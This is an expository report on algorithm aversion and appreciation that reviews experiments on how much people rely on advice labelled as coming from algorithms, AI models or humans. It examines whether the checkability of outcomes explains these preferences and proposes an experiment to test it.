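# Does the checkability of outcomes explain where people accept algorithmic judgment?

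## What are algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation?

People have resisted statistical prediction since the 1950s, when psychologists began to argue about whether a formula could judge a patient or a prisoner as well as a trained professional. Yet people now take advice from machines about their pensions, health and relationships. Researchers call the resistance algorithm aversion and the opposite tendency algorithm appreciation, and experiments have found evidence of both. One proposed explanation is checkability, the idea that people accept a machine's judgment where someone can find out whether it was correct and resist it where nobody can. Testing this idea requires clear definitions of both terms and attention to how researchers measure them, because studies that seem to contradict each other have often measured different things.

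### The clinical and statistical debate

Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, framed the debate in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* by comparing two ways of using facts about a person to make a prediction. In the clinical method, a professional weighs the facts and forms an impression. In the statistical method, an equation or table combines them by fixed rules.

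Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, trace the comparison between human and mechanical prediction back to a 1928 study of 3,000 offenders paroled in Illinois. The sociologist Ernest Burgess took 21 facts about each offender, such as age and number of previous offences, and counted how many were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists also gave their opinions. The psychiatrists did slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole and much worse at predicting who would fail. They also left a sizable share of cases undecided, while the count produced a prediction for every offender.

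By 1954 Meehl had found about 20 studies of this kind, and in all of them the statistical method matched or beat the professionals. The psychologist Robyn Dawes later gathered evidence that simple linear models (weighted sums of a few facts) outperformed experts at clinical diagnosis and at predicting how well graduate students would do. Grove and his colleagues collected 136 studies and found that the formula was clearly more accurate in 64, the clinician was clearly more accurate in 8, and the two were about equal in the other 64. A clear difference meant roughly 60% correct versus 50%, and in most of the studies the clinicians had more information than the formula.

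Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, points out that Meehl restricted his claim to questions with a small set of possible outcomes and scored formulas and clinicians on their average success. A clinician may know that a man who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays has just broken his leg, but that knowledge affects only one case in the average. Recht argues that a statistical method wins almost by definition under these rules. This limit matters for any argument about checking, because the superiority of formulas was found on questions whose answers eventually became known and could be tabulated. Meehl thought clinical expertise was indispensable for open-ended questions.

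Grove and Meehl report that the book caused considerable anxiety among clinicians, and that four decades later most professionals still relied on their own judgment. Dawes and others suggested reasons, including a wish for perfect forecasts and a feeling that formulas dehumanize the people they describe, but these suggestions rested mostly on anecdote. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, note that decades passed before anyone tested the supposed distrust of algorithms in experiments, and that the results were then mixed. When Logg and colleagues asked 119 academic researchers to predict the outcome of one of their experiments, the researchers on average still expected aversion, but the participants had shown appreciation.

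Recent behaviour fits the old picture poorly. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025), 2,302 British adults talked for 20 minutes with OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. Most discussed a question about their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of those who had discussed a personal question said they had followed the model's advice. So did 59.5% of the control group, who had received much less advice, which suggests that the 75% partly reflects a tendency to say yes to researchers.

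Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) recorded people's choices directly in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*. They asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension balance among eleven products, showed them a portfolio recommended by a GPT model, and let them revise their choices. About 81% did. Nearly all of these moved toward the recommendation, making about half of the suggested change. Judging by the title of an MIT Sloan press release, *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice*, asking AI about money is no longer unusual.

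Neither experiment varied how well people could check the advice or included a human adviser. The experiments show that many people follow advice from machines, but not whether the same people would have followed a person's advice more. Choi and colleagues state that their design does not directly test algorithm aversion.

### What the terms cover

This report uses "algorithm" broadly, to mean any mechanical procedure that produces a judgment, from a regression formula to a language model. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) uses a similarly broad definition for forecasting, which includes statistical models, decision rules and all other mechanical procedures. Everyday usage is narrower. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) gives the example of a commuter who takes public transport unless a taxi would save more than 20 minutes. The commuter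 is following an algorithm but probably wouldn't call it one. When Logg and colleagues asked 226 people to define the word, 42% described mathematics or an equation and 26% a step-by-step procedure.

Language models don't fit neatly into some older definitions of algorithmic judgment. Grove and Meehl required a mechanical prediction to be precisely reproducible, but a chatbot may give different answers to the same question. Language models still belong in the category because people who receive their output must also decide how far to let it replace human judgment.

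Algorithm aversion means relying less on an algorithm than on a human whose judgment is no better. Sunstein and Gaffe find that the term is also used more broadly, for people who prefer a human when the algorithm is more accurate, when nobody knows which is more accurate, and even when the human is more accurate. The definition used here excludes the last case because preferring the better judge is not a mistake. Under this stricter definition, nobody can identify aversion without knowing how accurate both the human and the algorithm are. Where the true answers never become known, an observer can see that people prefer a human adviser but cannot tell whether the preference makes their judgments less accurate.

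Algorithm appreciation means relying more on the same advice when it is labelled as coming from an algorithm than when it is labelled as coming from a person. Because the advice is identical, any difference in reliance must come from the label, and researchers can measure that difference even for questions that have no known answer. So aversion and appreciation are not exact opposites, although Sunstein and Gaffe treat them that way. Both terms can also describe the same population at different times. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were fairly willing to use a statistical model until they had seen it make mistakes.

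### Choosing a forecaster, or revising an estimate

Most of the evidence comes from two kinds of experiment. In one, participants choose whose forecasts will determine their pay. For example, in their first study, Dietvorst and colleagues asked 361 people to act as a business school admissions officer, reading eight facts about each past applicant (test scores, work experience and so on) and estimating where that person had ranked in the class. The researchers also described a statistical model, built from the records of hundreds of earlier students, that made the same estimates from the same facts.

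One group of participants first saw 15 of the model's forecasts next to the true results. A second group made 15 forecasts themselves and saw the true results, a third did both, and a fourth skipped this stage. Everyone then chose, once, whether the model's estimates or their own would count for the next ten applicants. Each estimate within five percentiles of the truth earned a dollar. This design varied outcome feedback, which means learning the true answer after a judgment, while keeping the task the same.

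A choice with money at stake is hard to fake, but it doesn't measure how strongly someone favours the model, because a person who slightly favours it and a person who trusts it completely choose the same option.

The other kind of experiment, which psychologists call the judge-advisor system, measures how much people rely on advice. A participant makes an estimate, receives advice, and then makes a final estimate. In one version, Logg and colleagues showed 202 people a photograph of a man and asked them to estimate his weight. Everyone then received the same advice, 163 pounds, but some read that it came from other people and others that it came from an algorithm. Both descriptions were true, since the figure was an average of earlier participants' guesses and averaging is a simple algorithm. The experiment varied only the label and not outcome feedback, since nobody learned the man's real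 weight before making a final estimate.

The usual measure in such experiments is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose a person first estimates 100, receives advice of 140 and settles on 130. They have moved 30 of the 40 units toward the advice, so the weight is 30/40, or 0.75. If they had settled on 115, the weight would be 15/40, or 0.375. A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and 1 means that they adopted it fully. The final estimate is an average of the advice and the first estimate, using this weight for the advice: 0.75 × 140 + 0.25 × 100 = 130.

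The measure is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, because the denominator is then zero. A person who moves away from the advice scores below 0, and one who overshoots it scores above 1; Logg and colleagues reset such scores to the nearer limit. A group average can also mislead, since 0.375 could come from eight people who each moved three eighths of the way to the advice, or from three who copied it and five who ignored it. Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, model advice-taking as a process in which people first reject the advice, accept it whole or decide to compromise, and only the compromisers then pick a point in between.

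### The human on the other side

A weight of 0.4 on an algorithm's advice is ordinary compared with how people treat advice in general, so it need not indicate distrust. When the advice is one randomly chosen person's estimate, a weight of about 0.5 usually gives the most accurate result, yet Logg and colleagues cite research in which people move only 30% to 35% of the way toward the advice. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, which pooled 129 datasets and 17,296 people, reports average movements of 32%, 37% and 48% toward advisers whose descriptions suggested low, neutral and high quality.

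Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, found that participants tended to give their own view more weight than an adviser's. An experiment that pits an algorithm against participants' own judgment therefore confounds their attitude to algorithms with their preference for their own opinions.

In an experiment with 403 people, Logg and colleagues tested whether people choose an algorithm less often when the alternative is their own estimate rather than another person's. Participants estimated where a US state ranked by number of departing airline passengers, and chose in advance whose estimate would determine their bonus. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the algorithm, compared with 66% when it was their own. Participants rated their own estimates above a stranger's, but confidence in the algorithm was nearly the same in both groups, so a change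 in how people saw the algorithm explains little of the 22-point drop. Checkability cannot explain it either, because both groups did the same task and no one had received feedback on outcomes.

Expert advisers also complicate the comparison. Patients who follow a doctor more than a computer may simply believe, perhaps correctly, that the doctor knows more. Logg and colleagues point out that there is no agreed standard for how much weight a single expert deserves. The cleanest comparisons therefore use advice of equal quality from both sources, ideally the same advice.

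### What people say and what they do

Stated trust, choice and actual use can differ even within one group of people. Himmelstein and Budescu (2023), in *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice*, asked participants to forecast geopolitical events. Participants said they preferred human advice on politics and algorithmic advice on economics, but these preferences did not affect how persuasive they found the advice when they revised their forecasts. The distance between the advice and their first forecast mattered more, as did how confident the adviser seemed compared with them. The experiments varied the subject and source of the advice, but did not compare forecasts that could be checked against events with questions that could not be checked. The stated preferences therefore give some evidence of how people see politics and economics, but little about the effect of checkability.

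Preferences also seemed to have little effect on how much participants revised when they could choose their adviser. *The impact of hybrid human–algorithm advice and cost on advice solicitation* (2025) describes two experiments in which participants had to request advice from the source they preferred before revising. They tended to pick advisers that combined human and algorithmic input when these were available, but they revised by similar amounts whichever source they picked.

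The gap has several plausible explanations. Rating an adviser has no consequences for the rater. Choosing between forecasters forces a comparison and allows no compromise, whereas a person revising an estimate may consider only one adviser and can move partway toward the advice. People also stick with an intuition even while admitting that another judgment is more likely to be right, so they can endorse an adviser without changing their estimate.

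The difference in method may even explain opposite findings. Harvey and De Baets (2025), in *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts*, observe that outcome feedback turned people from algorithmic forecasts toward human ones in some studies, while studies of time-series forecasts, which extend a run of past values, found the reverse. The first group of studies asked people to choose, while the time-series studies measured advice-taking. A claim that people "trust" algorithms more in one domain than another is therefore incomplete without saying whether the researchers measured choices or advice-taking.

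### Statistical models and AI assistants

In most experiments before 2025, researchers described simple statistical models to their participants. Dietvorst and colleagues told people about a model "put together by thoughtful analysts". In most of the experiments by Logg and colleagues, the algorithm only averaged other people's guesses, and in the one about airline passengers they described it as a statistical model that transportation analysts had developed. All these algorithms gave only a number, and participants could not ask where it came from. Today's AI assistants built on language models, by contrast, answer open-ended questions, give reasons and respond to objections.

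How much this changes is uncertain. Sunstein and Gaffe caution that the considerations behind algorithm aversion may differ for large language models. In the pension experiment, half of the participants saw a short written rationale beside the recommended portfolio, and Choi and colleagues detected no effect on how closely people followed the recommendation. But the rationale was one paragraph of fixed text, which is very different from a conversation. Choi and colleagues ran their experiment in spring 2024, and both they and Luettgau and colleagues used models that are less capable than newer ones.

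## What would it mean for checkability to explain them?

"Checkable" can mean at least five things, and a judgment can be checkable in one sense but not in another. For example, people can check a forecast of Saturday's weather on Sunday but not on Friday. An experiment that varies one kind of checkability is therefore weak evidence about the others.

### Five senses of "checkable"

In the most basic sense, a question is checkable if it has a true answer. A photographed crowd contains a definite number of people, even if nobody counts them. Whether a joke is funny depends on who hears it, and philosophers disagree about whether moral questions have true answers. This sense is close to task objectivity, which is how far people see a task as resting on measurable facts rather than on taste or intuition. But task objectivity is a perception, and people can be wrong about which questions have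 answers.

Demonstrability is a stricter condition, under which someone with the correct answer can show other people that it is correct. The psychologists Laughlin and Ellis set out four requirements for it in a 1986 paper on how groups solve mathematical problems. The group must share a system of concepts, such as arithmetic. It must have enough information to solve the problem, which a single equation with two unknowns does not provide. Members who have not solved the problem must know enough to recognise a correct solution, and the member who has solved it must have the ability, motivation and time to explain it. When these requirements are met, a group is likely to settle on the right answer as long as one member finds it, according to *The more the merrier*, a study of group size and decision-making.

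Tasks lie on a continuum between these "intellective" problems and "judgmental" ones that have no clear answer. In *Mortal Versus Machine*, Prahl (2018) illustrates the two ends with 2 + 2 and whether an animal is cute. He adds that a forecast can never be purely intellective, because nobody making one can know the future.

An answer can be much easier to recognise than to find. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) give an example from a test that asks for one word associated with three others. Few people can quickly find the word that goes with "dive", "light" and "rocket", yet everyone accepts "sky" on hearing it. Someone who gets that answer from a machine does not need to trust the machine, because they can check the answer themselves.

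Outcome feedback comes too late for the decision at hand and can only inform later ones. A shop manager cannot demonstrate in March that a forecast of April's sales is right, but in May the manager will know whether it was.

People may also call something checkable because they have the time or money to check it before they act. Checking could take a minute with a calculator or require a fee for a second medical opinion, and how much time or money it takes differs from person to person. People may not check even when it is easy. Kahneman and Klein discuss a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people think at once of 10 cents for the ball, which would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20. That check takes seconds, but about half of the students at universities such as MIT and Harvard gave the wrong answer, as did about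 90% at somewhat less selective ones.

Finally, whether an outcome can be observed may depend on which choice someone makes. A parole board can find out whether the people it released reoffended, but not whether the people it kept in prison would have done so if released. If an algorithm recommends against parole and the board agrees, no later event can show that the algorithm was wrong.

Irreducible uncertainty, the part of an outcome that no forecaster could predict, is separate from all five. Share prices are public every day, so anyone can check a prediction about them, yet Kahneman and Klein treat the future value of individual stocks as close to unpredictable. Conversely, whether a farmer used pesticide last summer is a settled fact, but a shopper has no easy way to find out. Where irreducible uncertainty is large, a wrong prediction is weak evidence of bad judgment, because a forecaster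 with good judgment can also be wrong.

The table applies these distinctions to typical cases of seven tasks.

| Task | Does a fact exist? | Can someone demonstrate the answer? | Does the outcome appear later? | Is a check before acting affordable? | Does the outcome appear whichever choice is made? | Irreducible uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sum | Yes | Yes | No need to wait | Yes | Yes | None |
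| Counting a crowd in a photograph | Yes | Yes, by marking every head | Only if someone counts | Sometimes, but counting is slow | Yes, if someone counts | None |
| A sales forecast | Yes, once the period ends | No | Yes | No | Partly: empty shelves hide unmet demand | Often large |
| A diagnosis | Yes | Sometimes, to specialists | Sometimes | Depends on the test | Partly: treatment hides how the illness would have developed | Small for the present illness, larger for its course |
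| A parole decision | Yes, if the person goes free | No | Yes, for detected offences | No | No | Large |
| Recommending a joke | Yes, for a given listener | No | Yes, at once | No, someone has to tell the joke | No, only for the joke told | Some |
| A moral choice | Disputed | No | Consequences may appear, but not whether the choice was right | No | No | Affects the consequences |

Sums and moral choices differ in almost every column, so comparing them cannot show which kind of checkability matters. Comparing crowd counts with sales forecasts is more useful because both have true answers, but someone can check a crowd count today and must wait for the sales figures to check a forecast.

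### Search, experience and credence goods

Economists have drawn similar distinctions between goods. In 1970 Phillip Nelson separated search goods, whose quality a buyer can judge before paying, from experience goods, whose quality the buyer can judge only by using them. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence qualities, which are "expensive to judge even after purchase". One product can have all three kinds of quality. Lantzy, Stewart and Hamilton (2014), in *Credence Services*, point out that a diner can see the price of a dish before ordering and judge its taste by eating it, but cannot tell even afterwards whether the ingredients were organic.

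Search qualities correspond to easy checks before acting, and experience qualities to outcome feedback. Credence goods are harder to place because economists define them in two ways (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011, *The Economics of Credence Goods*). Under one definition, buyers know what they want but cannot see whether they got it, as with organic food or low-emission electricity. The fact exists but is hard to verify. Under the other definition, buyers can see that their problem has gone away but do not know whether they needed what the expert sold them. A driver whose car runs again after an expensive repair cannot tell whether a cheaper one would have worked, just as the parole board cannot tell what would have happened if it had decided differently.

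A good can move between these categories. In *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) note that a customer might confirm a repair was necessary by inspecting the part the mechanic removed. Other goods fit none of the categories well. In *Addictive Treatment*, Jelnov (2025) models an incompetent doctor who prescribes a drug that relieves pain at once and causes addiction later. The patient gets feedback, but the early feedback is misleading.

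Most advisers in this literature are human, and its main concern is fraud. Dulleck and colleagues mention a survey that classed more than half of car repairs as unnecessary, and economists have since run experiments on how buyers and sellers behave in such markets. Lantzy and colleagues found that readers of online reviews trusted claims about what a customer had experienced more than claims the customer could not have verified, such as those about a doctor's knowledge. So people are wary of uncheckable claims from other people too. To explain algorithm aversion, checkability would have to affect reliance on algorithms more than reliance on humans.

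### Three claims of rising strength

The quantity to explain is therefore relative reliance, which can be written as:

relative reliance = weight of advice with an algorithm label − weight of advice with a human label

It is positive when people show algorithm appreciation and negative when they favour the human. At least three claims about it are called the checkability hypothesis, and each needs different evidence.

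The weakest claim is that relative reliance rises with checkability across tasks. Researchers can test it by comparing many tasks, much as Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019) did with tasks that seem objective or subjective. But this correlation could arise even if nobody cared about checking. Kahneman and Klein's conditions for building an algorithm include a reliable, measurable criterion and a body of similar cases, so good algorithms tend to exist where someone has recorded outcomes. If people relied on algorithms wherever algorithms worked well, the same pattern would appear.

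A stronger, causal claim is that changing checkability alone changes relative reliance. Suppose that people who expect to learn the answer give an algorithm's advice a weight of 0.50 and a person's advice 0.40, while people who will never learn it give weights of 0.30 and 0.35. Relative reliance is 0.10 in the first group and −0.05 in the second, so expecting to learn the answer raised it by 0.15. Suppose instead that both weights are 0.50 when people expect to learn the answer and 0.30 when they don't. Relative reliance is then zero in both groups, so checkability has a large effect on how much people rely on advice but doesn't explain how much they rely on algorithms relative to people.

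The strongest claim is that differences in checkability fully explain why people rely on algorithms more in some domains than in others. If people rely on them more for sales forecasts than for diagnoses, that difference should disappear when the forecasts and diagnoses are equally easy to check. This claim can be false even if checkability does affect reliance, because checkability might account for a third of the gap and something else, such as the moral stakes of medicine, for the rest.

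### Why checking could help algorithms or hurt them

Research on trust in advisers gives one reason to expect a positive effect. Prahl describes an influential model in which people assess an adviser's ability, benevolence (whether the adviser means well) and integrity (whether the adviser holds acceptable principles). Checking results gives evidence of ability. When nobody can check, people have to rely more on the other two qualities. They may see these in a doctor who listens and would take the blame for a mistake, but a formula has no intentions to assess. If so, trust in an algorithm falls more than trust in a human adviser when checking becomes impossible. This argument gives no reason to think that a fact matters if nobody can discover it, since such a fact is not evidence of anyone's ability.

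Another reason is that formulas often outperform professionals, so people who saw enough results from both should come to prefer the formula. This effect of outcome feedback would take time to appear. An easy check before acting could work immediately, because it limits the harm bad advice can do. But it also limits the harm from bad human advice, so it would raise reliance on algorithms relative to humans only if people feared the algorithms' mistakes more.

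The opposite prediction is that checking reveals errors and so puts people off algorithms. Prahl reviews evidence that people expect machines to be consistent and nearly perfect, but expect other people to make mistakes sometimes. A machine's mistake therefore disappoints them more, and they lose trust in an automated adviser faster than in an equally reliable human. In his own experiments, too, participants judged automated advisers more harshly after bad advice. Consistent with this, Dietvorst and colleagues found that errors put people off a statistical model. If this is the main effect of checking, algorithms should be most popular where nobody finds out about their errors.

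Both predictions could be right about different tasks. Feedback on a program that adds up numbers will reveal almost no mistakes, while feedback on a sales forecast will often reveal them, however good the method, because sales are partly unpredictable. Kahneman and Klein make the same point about comparisons between clinicians and formulas, in which the formulas were often wrong, but less often than the clinicians. Outcome feedback may therefore raise reliance on algorithms that are nearly always right and lower it where even the best forecaster makes frequent errors. Researchers who vary feedback need to vary the error rate as well, or they may mistake an effect of errors for an effect of checkability.

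### An experiment that would isolate the effect

Dietvorst and colleagues varied outcome feedback, and Logg and colleagues varied whether advice was labeled as coming from a person or an algorithm. A study has to vary both to test whether checkability causes people to accept algorithmic judgment.

A combined experiment could ask participants to estimate the size of a crowd in a photograph, show them advice of, say, 1,200 people, and let them revise. Half would read that the advice came from an algorithm and half that it came from other people. As in the experiment by Logg and colleagues, using an average of earlier guesses would make both labels true. The researchers would then divide each half into three groups:

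- One group would never learn the true number.
- One group would learn it after each final estimate.
- One group would know from the start that, after revising, they could pay a small fee to see an exact count before committing to an answer.

Everyone would see the same photographs and advice, and earn the same bonus for accuracy. They would receive the bonus as a single sum at the end, because a separate payment for each photograph would reveal how close each answer had been.

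On the first photograph, nobody would have seen any results yet, so a difference between the groups could come only from expecting a check. On later photographs, people who saw the true numbers would also have learned how good the advice was. Comparing early and late rounds would separate the reassurance of expecting a check from the effect of a track record. Repeating the experiment with more and less accurate advice would test whether errors reverse the result.

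If the causal claim is true, relative reliance should be higher in the groups that can check. If those groups gave more weight to advice, but by the same amount under both labels, the claim would be false for this task. To test the strongest claim, researchers would have to run the same design in several domains and measure how much of the gap between domains remained once the conditions for checking were equal.

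This design varies outcome feedback and how hard answers are to verify. Researchers could vary demonstrability by giving some participants a copy of the photograph with every head marked and numbered. To vary whether people see outcomes for both options, they could ask people to choose between two job applicants, then reveal the later performance of either the chosen applicant or both. But they cannot vary whether a question has a true answer or reveal the correct answer to a moral dilemma. Evidence about moral advice therefore has to come largely from comparisons between tasks, where other explanations are harder to rule out.

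### When feedback justifies trust

Even if feedback leads people to trust an algorithm, their trust may not be reasonable. Kahneman and Klein addressed the same problem for human intuition. Kahneman had documented errors of judgment and Klein had studied the successes of experts such as firefighters, but they agreed that intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must contain stable relationships between the available cues and what happens next, and the person must have had a good opportunity to learn them, with rapid and clear feedback. The person's confidence is not a reliable sign that either condition is met.

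Someone learning when to rely on an algorithm faces similar conditions, and small differences in accuracy are hard to see. Suppose a formula is right 60% of the time and a clinician 50%. If a patient sees ten independent cases from each, the clinician will do at least as well as the formula about 41% of the time. After 100 cases from each, the chance is still about 9%. Many honest observers who have seen only a few cases would therefore conclude that the formula has no advantage.

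More cases solve that problem, but they do not help when the feedback itself is skewed. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) compares the setting in which people learn with the setting in which they apply the lesson. The two match in a kind environment, apart from random noise, and differ systematically in a wicked one. The paper's best-known example is a New York physician of the early twentieth century who was famous for spotting typhoid before it developed. He examined patients' tongues with his fingers, moved from one patient to the next, and spread the disease he was predicting, so the many outcomes he saw all seemed to confirm his skill.

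Hogarth and colleagues also describe a personnel manager who uses a test to select job candidates. The manager never sees how the rejected candidates would have performed, and the people hired may do well because they had good mentors. The applicant pool may also change without the manager noticing, making a test with an excellent record less useful. Each of these problems could mislead someone who judges a hiring algorithm by its results.

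Wicked feedback can also produce unjustified distrust. Hogarth and colleagues discuss the "hot stove" effect, in which people avoid whatever led to a bad result and so never discover that the result was unusual. A manager who abandons a forecasting program after one poor month will not see its later successes unless someone keeps recording its forecasts. A few early errors could therefore sustain algorithm aversion indefinitely, even in a business where every sales figure eventually becomes known.

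These difficulties matter most in some of the settings where algorithms have the most to offer. Kahneman and Klein conclude that algorithms clearly outperform people in two different kinds of environment. In highly predictable ones, people make mistakes because their attention lapses, and a user can soon see that the algorithm is dependable. In environments with only weak regularities, algorithms do better by using faint cues consistently, and their advantage is hard to notice case by case. Their example is lending, where few borrowers default and algorithms have largely replaced the judgment of loan officers. A single officer watching loans succeed or fail would have struggled to see the improvement. A bank can see it by pooling thousands of loans, although it has no record of whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid.

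## Do people prefer algorithms for tasks that seem objective?

Researchers have often compared how people react to algorithms on tasks that seem objective or subjective. These comparisons mostly provide evidence about the weakest version of the checkability hypothesis, that people rely on algorithms relatively more where answers are easier to check. This is because the tasks usually differ in other ways too. The results also conflict. Facebook users clicked on adverts for dating advice far more often when the adviser was human, but in a different experiment, people predicting romantic attraction gave advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm.

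### Dating advice and financial advice

Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019), in *Let the Machine Decide*, summarise four online experiments with more than 1,400 people and two field experiments with more than 56,000. People saw data analysis and giving directions as very objective, and considered algorithms better than human experts at both. They saw hiring employees and recommending romantic partners as subjective, and considered human experts better. They were also more willing to rely on algorithms they had used before, and less willing when a mistake would have serious consequences. Many people already use a phone to find their way, but few have used a program to hire anyone, so we can't tell from these ratings whether objectivity or familiarity explains the preference.

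The first field study in *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (Boston University, 2020) used four Facebook adverts, which offered dating or financial advice from either a human or an algorithm. For dating advice, 2.1% of viewers clicked when the adviser was human and 0.5% when it was an algorithm. For financial advice, the rates were 1.8% and 1.6%, too close to count as a difference. So the algorithm's disadvantage disappeared on the more objective subject, but viewers did not prefer it to the human. Clicks are real behaviour, but they show curiosity about an adviser, not willingness to follow the advice.

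The outcomes of dating advice are easier to check than those of financial advice in some ways and harder in others. People usually know soon after a date whether they enjoyed it, whereas an investment may take years to pay off. If quick feedback made algorithms acceptable, people should have accepted their advice more readily about dating than about finance. But an investor can look up how the rejected shares performed, while nobody can find out how an evening with someone else would have gone. The adverts varied the subject and source of the advice, but did not separately vary how soon people learn the outcome or whether they can learn how the alternatives turned out.

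The dating result may also be fragile. *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) cites a 2024 study by Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen that found little aversion to algorithms in either finance or dating.

Both adverts in the second field study offered algorithmic dating advice, but one added that, according to studies, objective and quantifiable data were "the best way to choose who to date". This advert drew more clicks. The added sentence did not make a good match any easier to recognise. People may have clicked because it claimed that the method works, whether or not it made the task seem more objective. Neither advert made the same claim for a human adviser, so the study cannot show that reliance on the algorithm rose relative to reliance on a human.

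An experiment on stock prices is more useful here because the true answer would become public whatever participants believed about the task. Castelo and colleagues told some participants that prices depend on objective numerical indicators, and told others that feelings and intuition drive prices. Reliance on an algorithm to predict a stock index averaged 0.41 in the first group and 0.22 in the second. Other participants received the same descriptions but also read about algorithms that create art and music and understand emotions. Their averages were 0.40 and 0.36, and the effect of the framing disappeared.

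Both changes affected reliance, though neither affected whether or when anyone could check the prediction. Castelo and colleagues argue that people think machines are capable of logic but not intuition or emotion, and so expect them to do badly at tasks that seem to need intuition or emotion. This explanation fits the data well, but the scores measure only reliance on the algorithm, not whether people would trust a human more. Someone who hears that feelings drive share prices may conclude that neither humans nor machines can forecast them.

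### Measurable answers and intuitive methods

Castelo and colleagues define objective tasks as those that involve "quantifiable and measurable facts", and subjective tasks as those that are open to interpretation and based more on opinion or intuition. This definition combines two separate properties: whether the answer can be measured, and whether people reach it by calculation or by intuition. Only the first bears on checkability, because if an answer can be measured, then a true answer exists and there is some way to find it. We would still need to know who can measure it, when, and with how much effort or expense.

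How objective a task seems often doesn't match how checkable its outcomes are. Employers can measure how well a new employee performs, yet people see hiring as a job for intuition. Castelo and colleagues changed how objective a task seemed by describing the method. The dating advert praised data as a way of choosing a partner, and the stock experiment described what drives prices. Their causal evidence is therefore about whether people think calculation suits a task, because the experiments didn't change how checkable the outcomes were in any sense.

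Checkability may still play an indirect part. Castelo and colleagues recommend showing consumers evidence that an algorithm outperforms humans, but warn that people find such evidence less convincing when a task seems subjective. One possible reason is that they doubt anyone can score the answers. Someone who thinks compatibility can't be measured, for example, has little reason to trust evidence that a program predicts it well.

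### A man's weight, a song's rank and a stranger's charm

Logg and colleagues found appreciation on tasks chosen to range from objective to very subjective. In the first experiment, described earlier, participants estimated a man's weight from a photograph. In the second, 215 people predicted where ten songs would rank on the *Billboard* Hot 100 after seeing a graph of each song's earlier ranks. In the third, 286 people read a description of a woman named Julia or a man named Mike and saw a photograph of a possible partner. They then predicted, on scales from 1 to 100, how attractive and funny Julia or Mike would find that person and how much they would enjoy a dinner date.

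Each experiment varied only the label on the advice. The table gives the average weight of advice under each label.

| Task | Labelled as people's | Labelled as an algorithm's | Difference | Does a true answer exist? | Could participants check before revising? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A man's weight | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.15 | Yes | No |
| Songs' chart ranks | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.16 | Yes, once the chart appears | No, and the researchers asked them not to search online |
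| Romantic attraction | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.12 | Probably not | No |

Labeling advice as coming from an algorithm increased people's reliance on it in every case, and by similar amounts. The attraction task is especially hard for the checkability hypothesis to explain. The descriptions of Julia and Mike were identical apart from the pronouns, so both characters were presumably invented, and there was no fact about whom either would find funny to check the advice against. People still preferred the algorithm's advice to the same advice from 48 people.

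In all three experiments, participants could roughly check the advice by comparing it with their own first estimate, but they seem to have made little use of this check. In the weight experiment, how much people relied on the advice was unrelated to what they had first guessed or how confident they had been. People who were comfortable with numbers relied more on the algorithm than others did, but no more on advice from other people.

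Several differences could explain why people favoured a human in the dating adverts but an algorithm in the matchmaking experiment. The matchmakers were predicting someone else's taste, not choosing a partner for themselves. Their human advisers were strangers with no special skill, whereas someone who advertises dating advice presumably claims some. The matchmakers also had to answer with a number, which can make a question look measurable when it isn't. Logg and colleagues thought it reasonable to prefer a close friend to a "black box" on matters of personal taste, and suggested that people may be more comfortable with algorithms where there is "a concrete, external standard of accuracy". Their experiments show that people can favour an algorithm even without such a standard.

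People also preferred the algorithm when they could compare the two advisers directly. In another experiment with 154 people and the same photograph, the human adviser was a single earlier participant. People gave the advice a weight of 0.35 when it was attributed to that participant and 0.50 when it was attributed to an algorithm. When a third group could choose which adviser to hear from, 39 of 52 people chose the algorithm. In the airline experiment, the participants who favoured the algorithm had nothing to check it against, because they chose before seeing any information about the state they would have to rank.

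People can rely more on an algorithm than on another person and still rely on it too little. In a follow-up with 671 people, Logg and colleagues told participants that the human advice came from one randomly chosen person and that the algorithm's estimate was based on 314 people. The ideal weight for a single stranger's guess is 0.5, but for an average of 314 guesses it is close to 1, because one more opinion adds almost nothing. Participants gave the stranger's guess a weight of about 0.25 and the algorithm's estimate about 0.34, so they fell much further short of the ideal with the algorithm.

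### Professionals who discounted everyone

The same researchers found a group that did not show this appreciation. They gave four questions to 301 people recruited online and to 70 professionals who worked on national security for the US government. One question asked for the man's weight. The others asked for the probability that Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, that a Western government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack before the end of that year, and that Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union before July 2017.

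The online participants gave more weight to advice when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm rather than a person. The professionals gave unusually little weight to advice from either source, which made their forecasts less accurate. The two groups forecast about equally well when the advice was labelled as human, but the online participants did better when it was labelled as an algorithm's, because they relied on it more.

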